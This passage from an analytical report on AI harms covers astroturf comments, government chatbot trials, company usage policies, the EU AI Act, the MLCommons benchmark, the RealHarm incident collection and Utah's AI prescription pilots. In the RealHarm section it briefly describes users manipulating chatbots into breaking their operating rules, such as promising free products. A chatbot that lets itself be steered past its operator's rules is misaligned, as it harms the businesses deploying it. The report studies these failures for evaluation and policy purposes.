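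Using AI to write a comment isn't necessarily deceptive. Campaigns have long given supporters form letters to sign, and a resident with little time or poor English may reasonably ask a model for help. The serious allegation is that the campaign submitted comments in the names of people who had not agreed. Agency staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they had not written to the agency, according to CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General* (2026). Without the sample size, we can't estimate how many comments were false, since three out of ten would suggest widespread fraud, while three out of a thousand could be people who forgot.

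It is also uncertain whether the comments decided the vote. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, credited the platform with making "the ultimate difference", but consultants have a commercial reason to exaggerate their success. Opposition from Southern California Gas and other businesses had already led the agency to weaken its original proposal. At least two of the seven opponents would have had to switch sides for the rules to win a majority.

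The possible stakes are much larger than in the other cases. The agency estimated that the rules would prevent 2,490 premature deaths over the coming decades, according to *Southern California Air Regulators Reject Healthy Air Standards*, a statement by Earthjustice, an environmental group that supported the rules. If false comments changed the result, the harm would belong in category 1 of the 2022 scheme. Nobody can identify the people who would die, so none of them can appeal. The board agreed to consider alternatives, according to Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*, and could adopt similar rules later. But a gas furnace installed before then may run for 15 years or more.

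Twenty-two state and local officials asked prosecutors in March 2026 to investigate this campaign and another one, according to CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026). A group in the San Francisco Bay Area faced a similar accusation over rules on gas water heaters. The group claimed victory after regulators recommended a delay, according to Green's *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (2026).

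California's Senate Bill 1159, a proposed remedy described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), would specify that AI systems are not a "person" or a "member of the public" under the state's public-records and open-meeting laws. This could help an agency disregard an autonomous program that submits its own comments. It helps less when a comment carries a real resident's name, because the agency still has to find out whether that resident agreed to it. Contacting a random sample of senders before the vote would address that problem.

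### A restriction on appeals in Ireland

Controls on machine-written text can make it harder for people to reach the government. Ireland's Office of the Commissioner for Environmental Information hears appeals over requests for environmental information. In April 2026, it stopped accepting appeals by email, partly because of long AI-written submissions with errors and irrelevant material. People must now use a form on its website or send a letter, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026).

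Internal messages show that officials disagreed about the change. Some thought the form's word limit would make appeals easier to read and reduce the risk of missing an important point. Others replied that people could paste AI text into the form, and that the restriction could cause problems for people who struggle with technology. The office told TheStory.ie that it had no evidence of automated appeals, only of much more AI use in submissions. Each appeal costs €50, which probably discourages mass filing. One official suggested encouraging people to use the form but still accepting emails from those who need to send them, which would be a good compromise.

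### Official trials in Britain

British government trials provide evidence of more successful use. The Government Digital Service reported in June 2025 that 20,000 civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation by the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that the time saved raised productivity. The most plausible uses, such as drafting emails and summarizing meetings, leave the employee responsible for the result.

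In a pilot of GOV.UK Chat, which answered the public's questions using pages from the government's website, nearly 70% of users found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. The developers still concluded in January 2024 that the tool was not accurate enough for an official government site, and they continued testing. User satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy because people can be satisfied with wrong answers. A New York employer, for example, might have been satisfied with the false answer that he could keep his workers' tips.

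Models can also help officials read public comments. The British government reported in 2025 that a tool called Consult had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, with results nearly identical to those of officials. Government bodies published all of these findings about their own projects, so the findings may overrepresent successes, unlike the news stories, which may overrepresent failures. But they show that a government can test a model before relying on it and hold it back if it isn't ready.

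### What made the errors serious

The cases differ most in whether anyone could stop an error, discover it or undo it.

| Case | Did someone check the output? | Could the people affected learn of the error? | Could the harm be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's chatbot | The city told users to check it themselves | Tenants and workers never saw the answers | The city could remove the chatbot, but a rejected tenant might not get the apartment |
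| Humanities grants | Yes, but DOGE overruled the acting chair | Only through a lawsuit | Partly, after 13 months |
| Veterans Affairs contracts | Disputed | The VA did not disclose the AI's role | The VA could sign new contracts, but not recover the lost time |
| Deloitte's report | Not well enough before publication | Yes, because the footnotes were public | Largely, within three months |
| Nevada County cases | Under investigation | Defense lawyers could check the filings | A court can correct a case, but time in jail is lost |
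| Clean-air comments | Staff contacted a sample of senders | Residents might learn only if staff contacted them | The board can vote again, but pollution continues meanwhile |

The error rate mainly affects how likely a harm is, while three features of the process have more effect on its severity. A genuine review can stop a repeated mistake after a few cases, before it affects thousands of people. Notice and a right of appeal shorten the time a victim lives with the mistake. If someone can reverse the decision, a wrongly refused benefit means a late payment rather than a lost home.

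Suppose two benefits offices each use a model to draft 10,000 decisions. The number of mistakes that remain is:

lasting errors = decisions × error rate × share missed by reviewers × share not corrected on appeal

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the model | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors that reviewers miss | 10% | 100%, because nobody checks |
| Share of remaining errors not corrected on appeal | 20% | 90%, because letters give no reasons |
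| Lasting errors | 20 | 90 |

Office A's model makes ten times as many mistakes, but fewer than a quarter as many remain uncorrected. These numbers are invented, and a real office could not assume that its reviewers will keep catching 90% of the errors. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth decision has a reason to read carefully, but might start approving decisions unread if the model improved to one mistake in a hundred.

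## How laws, company policies, incident collections and experts rank these uses

Human review costs money, so lawmakers and AI companies require it only for the uses that worry them most. The European Union, OpenAI and Anthropic all single out hiring and credit, but they disagree about elections and policing.

### OpenAI's twelve areas

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on November 20, forbid customers to automate "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas" unless a person reviews them. An action is high-stakes if it materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI's examples of sensitive areas are critical infrastructure, education, housing, employment, finance and credit, insurance, law, medicine, essential government services, safety components of products, migration, national security, intelligence and law enforcement.

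The October 2025 version had thirteen areas, according to a copy at Practice Source, and the list is now shorter only because OpenAI merged two of them. More importantly, the old rule covered "decisions", while the new one also covers transactions, submissions and other steps. The new rule therefore applies if a software agent files someone's asylum papers with a mistake in them, even though the agent made no decision.

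OpenAI also forbids tools that give people tailored advice requiring a license, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The pharmacy's chatbot would break this rule if it answered the warfarin question without a pharmacist, though the customer could still ask ChatGPT herself.

Enforcement is difficult. Until November 2022, OpenAI required customers to register their applications, so it had some idea of what they were building. It then replaced registration with monitoring for violations. Monitoring can show that a customer is ranking job applicants, but not whether a manager reads the applications before rejecting anyone.

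### Anthropic's more detailed requirements

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API usage policy*. The policy classes recommendations in eleven areas as high-risk: legal advice, medicine, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, access to healthcare, public benefits, and legal status and adjudication.

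In these areas, a qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and must have the authority to change it. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. The review requirement partly answers Khlaaf's complaint that "human in the loop" is vague. The acting chair of the National Endowment for the Humanities, whom DOGE overruled, would not have been an adequate reviewer.

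Anthropic has separate rules for six kinds of physical action, including moving through shared spaces, giving drugs and running industrial processes. Someone must be able to stop the equipment at any time, and it must enter a safe state if it loses its connection to the model. The equipment or an independent controller must also enforce limits, such as those on speed, pressure and dose, which is the independent interlock that engineers recommend.

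Certain decisions that wholly favor the applicant, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit, do not require human review. The exemption makes sense because a wrong refusal usually hurts an applicant more than a wrong approval does, though someone who receives a benefit by mistake may later have to repay it.

Under Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update*, the high-risk requirements applied to output shown to consumers but not to dealings between businesses. An employer who ranked applicants internally could have argued that the requirements didn't apply, even though the applicants had no chance of spotting a mistake. The current policy explicitly covers screening and ranking candidates.

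The two companies differ most clearly on policing. Anthropic bans using its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence. OpenAI permits law-enforcement uses that it has reviewed and approved. Both reserve the right to make exceptions, Anthropic for certain government customers and OpenAI for specific partners.

### The EU's bans and high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. It bans some purposes, such as social scoring, or rating people by their behavior or traits and treating them worse as a result. It classifies others as high-risk and imposes duties such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

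Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay gives standards bodies time to finish the technical standards that companies will need, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. The amendment also added two bans, which AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* summarizes.

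| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Original bans, including social scoring and harmful manipulation | February 2, 2025 |
| Bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for AI safety components in products covered by EU safety law | August 2, 2028 |

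Until December 2027, a European employer who uses Claude to rank applicants must therefore follow Anthropic's rule on human review, but not the Act's. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment extends the legal grounds for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make bias easier to detect before then, because an auditor often can't tell whether a model treats ethnic groups differently without knowing which applicants belong to them.

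Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it appears, because the companies write their policies with the law in mind. OpenAI's bans on social scoring, inferring emotions at work or school, and predicting crimes from profiles alone closely match bans in the Act. In January 2025, four days before the EU's bans took effect, OpenAI updated its policies to clarify what "applicable laws" prohibit.

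### The MLCommons categories

MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems, takes another approach with its AILuminate benchmark, which grades what a chatbot writes. The benchmark has twelve hazard categories:

- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons
- **Nonphysical:** intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate, and privacy
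- **Dependent on context:** specialized advice and sexual content

A possible thirteenth category covers elections and disinformation. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a safety filter that is based on the twelve categories and omits this one because that part of the standard was still unstable.

The official test contains 1,000 prompts for each category. To earn the top grade, a chatbot must give unacceptable answers to fewer than 0.1% of the prompts, or fewer than 12 in 12,000. The overall grade gives no extra weight to severe harms, so help with a chemical weapon counts the same as a defamatory sentence. However, MLCommons also grades each category separately.

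The rule for specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, is lenient because graders check whether an answer includes a disclaimer, not whether it is correct. The pharmacy's chatbot would have passed if it had approved the ibuprofen but told the customer to check with a doctor, while a chatbot that gave the correct polling hours without a disclaimer would fail. Checking only for disclaimers makes grading easier, since no one has to verify thousands of answers.

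### Which of the six applications each list includes

The lists use different headings, so matching them to the six applications requires some judgment.

| Application source | OpenAI | Anthropic | EU AI Act | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human health | Yes | Yes | Partly, for example emergency triage | Medical advice and self-harm |
| Opportunity and livelihood | Yes | Yes | Mostly, but not private renting | Financial advice only |
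| Social and political cues | No | Open hatred and discrimination only | No | Hate only |
| Microtargeting | Bans profiling, campaigning and exploiting vulnerable people | Bans manipulative techniques and predatory lending | Bans harmful manipulation; influencing voters is high-risk | Fraud only |
| Integrations to safety-critical systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, though it covers help with weapons |
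| Government and civics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Legal and electoral advice only |

These rules restrict the lender who targets newly unemployed people more than the rules on campaigning do. Anthropic forbids abusive practices that exploit someone's social or economic situation, and names predatory lending as an example. OpenAI forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Both companies would still have to recognize the scheme from what may look like requests for ordinary advertising copy.

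Job applicants are missing from the last column because the MLCommons benchmark tests single exchanges and leaves out hazards, such as bias, that appear only over repeated interactions. For the same reason, it can't detect a chatbot that gradually reinforces a delusion.

### One chatbot, five ratings

The lists rank different things. The EU considers a system's purpose and the rights it could affect. A company decides what to permit based partly on its legal exposure and reputation. Khlaaf and colleagues rank outcomes, and MLCommons grades text.

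Suppose a campaign uses a chatbot to text undecided voters in favor of one candidate. The chatbot discloses that it is an AI and makes only true claims.

| Scheme | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Forbidden | It is political campaigning |
| Anthropic | Apparently allowed | It deceives nobody and doesn't hide that it is artificial |
| EU AI Act | High-risk, with duties from December 2027 | Its purpose is to influence how people vote |
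| 2022 severity categories | Probably none | Nobody is injured or misled |
| MLCommons | No category for persuasion | Its categories cover advice about elections but not arguments for a candidate |

If the same chatbot gives thousands of people the wrong registration deadline, the harm becomes category 2 in the 2022 scheme. But the chatbot's classification under the AI Act doesn't change, because its purpose is the same.

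That stability is useful, since a company knows its product's purpose before launch but can only guess at the outcomes. But purpose is a crude guide to the severity of harm. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*). A false fraud alert that freezes an account the day before rent is due could hurt someone more than a slightly low credit score.

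### What RealHarm counts

For *RealHarm*, a collection of real failures, researchers at the testing company Giskard reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and kept 68 in which a chatbot or similar application misbehaved.

| Question | Share of the 68 incidents |
|---|---|
| What caused the failure? | Flaws in the model 76%, intentional abuse 15%, technical flaws 9% |
| What main harm did the company suffer? | Damage to its reputation 87%, legal liability about 10%, financial loss about 3% (two cases) |
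| What happened to the application? | No change 69%, a fix 19%, a shutdown 12% |

Misinformation is the most common hazard, accounting for more than a third of the incidents. Next, at about 10% each, are "interaction disconnect", where the chatbot loses track of the conversation, and "operational disruption", where a user gets the chatbot to break its operating rules and, for example, promise free products. Operational disruption was more likely to have medium or high impact.

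"Impact" here means harm to the company that deployed the chatbot. An incident counts as high-impact if, for example, it attracts negative coverage in major international media. In one of the two financial cases, Google's Bard chatbot made a factual error in a promotional video, which contributed to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. The 2022 scheme has no category for financial loss, so this incident would barely count under it. A wrong dose that injured one patient and never reached the press would count for much more under that scheme, but it would not appear in *RealHarm*.

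*RealHarm*'s method of gathering cases makes reputational harm look more common than it is. Each case needed a public report and the text of at least a large part of the conversation. An embarrassing screenshot easily meets both requirements, but a rejected job applicant has no conversation to post. The collection also excludes systems that don't hold conversations, which removes most hiring, lending and industrial uses. *RealHarm* warns against using its 68 cases as a quantitative benchmark.

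The cases are more informative about safeguards. Giskard tested ten moderation systems, which try to detect harmful messages, and general language models on the same task. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 8 of the 68 conversations, and Microsoft's Azure system flagged 33. Such filters look mainly for hate, violence and similar content, and they can't recognize false claims without a reliable source of facts. When given a list of the hazard categories, GPT-4o flagged 61 conversations, with 5 false alarms on corrected versions. This result may overstate its accuracy, because GPT-4o had also drafted the corrected versions.

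### Utah's trial of AI prescriptions

Regulators can also change how dangerous a use is. In October 2026, Utah let the company Nolla Health begin a one-year pilot in which software prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Patients submit photographs of their face and a medical history, and the app calculates an "acne severity score" (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

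Doctors' involvement decreases in three stages, which ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Prescriptions the software has already issued, every day |
| 3 | The rest | A sample of issued prescriptions, every week |

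The limits on the task reduce severity more than the stages do. The software can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, so it can't prescribe isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause serious birth defects. It refers severe cases to a doctor. The most likely bad result is irritated skin or acne that doesn't clear, which is category 4 in the 2022 scheme. Worse harm is still possible because the software could mistake a more serious condition for acne.

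Restricting the task also makes the staged loosening easier to justify. If 500 patients used the software without a serious problem, the rate of serious problems would probably be below 3/500, or 0.6%. That is level C on the military bands. The 2022 table accepts level C for minor harms but not for deadly ones, so this record would be reassuring for a cream but inadequate for a drug that can kill.

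Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the software's recommendations in real cases. If all the other recommendations were mistakes, up to 20 of the 500 patients in the second stage could get the wrong treatment before a doctor noticed. Some disagreements are probably differences of opinion.

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the software's output. OpenAI, by contrast, pointed to its terms in response to the bromide case. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive only its own rules, which leaves open whether the software needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration.

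The second and third stages would violate Anthropic's policy because patients receive prescriptions before a qualified person reviews them. They would probably need an exception under OpenAI's policy. The companies require human review for all treatments, however mild. Khlaaf and colleagues suggest choosing controls by the ALARP principle, under which the remaining risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", given the cost of each control. By that standard, requiring a doctor's approval is clearly justified for chemotherapy but perhaps not for every acne cream prescription.

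### Doctors' objections to an earlier pilot

Utah's earlier pilot began in January 2026 with the company Doctronic. It appears safer at first because the software only renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

But the drugs treat conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and a wrong renewal could put someone in the hospital. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter that strongly recommended suspending the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it, according to the state's reply, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

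The board's view is worth taking seriously because its members know what these drugs can do, though doctors also have a professional interest in who may prescribe. Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts don't necessarily oppose AI prescribing, but want such systems to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors.

A first prescription requires a new medical judgment, so a ranking by task would put it above a renewal. But a ranking by outcome would probably put a renewed diabetes drug above a new acne cream.

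### Uses that several lists omit

The largest gap in coverage is false general information, such as a wrong voting deadline or New York's advice that employers could take workers' tips. Anthropic exempts explanations of what a law says from its high-risk requirements, unless they apply the law to someone's circumstances. OpenAI's rule on human review covers actions, which usually excludes answers to questions. The AI Act classifies an information chatbot as high-risk only if it has a listed purpose, such as deciding who receives benefits. MLCommons covers advice on elections and law but doesn't check whether the advice is accurate.

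There is a good reason for this gap, since most people would get no explanation of tenancy law if a lawyer had to approve every one. But misinformation is the most common hazard in *RealHarm*, and one wrong answer can reach thousands of people. Requiring operators of official chatbots to test and correct the answers would cost much less than reviewing each conversation.

Another gap is that none of the lists treats companionship with a general chatbot as a high-risk use in itself, even when someone talks to it for hours every night. The companies forbid encouraging self-harm, and Anthropic requires consumer chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but neither rule addresses a chatbot that increasingly agrees with a user's suspicions.

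Decisions about organizations can also be exempt, because Anthropic excludes business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. This may include reviewing a museum's grant or a hospital's equipment contract. Patients depend on that equipment, but the model makes no decision about any of them.

None of the six applications in the 2022 list clearly includes sexual images of children, although the EU, MLCommons and both companies have rules or tests for them. This gap is understandable in an analysis of a model that wrote code.

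### Harms that belong to no single application

Privacy is a problem in every application, and software agents make it worse because they pass data between services. Rijo (2026), in *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*, reports that a draft from MLCommons lists 25 privacy risks from such agents and that benchmarks are planned for 2027. For example, an agent that books a medical appointment might put the diagnosis on an employer's calendar, and neither the clinic nor the employer would necessarily count this as a failure of its own system.

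Khlaaf and colleagues list several other harms under economic and environmental impacts, separate from the applications. A model that writes code could displace programmers, concentrate power in the companies that control it, and use a lot of energy. A seller that blocks whole countries may widen the gap between rich and poor ones. Each customer can reasonably regard its own contribution to these harms as negligible. The seller can better measure some of the total, such as energy use, but it can't count the jobs lost across an economy where its competitors sell similar models.
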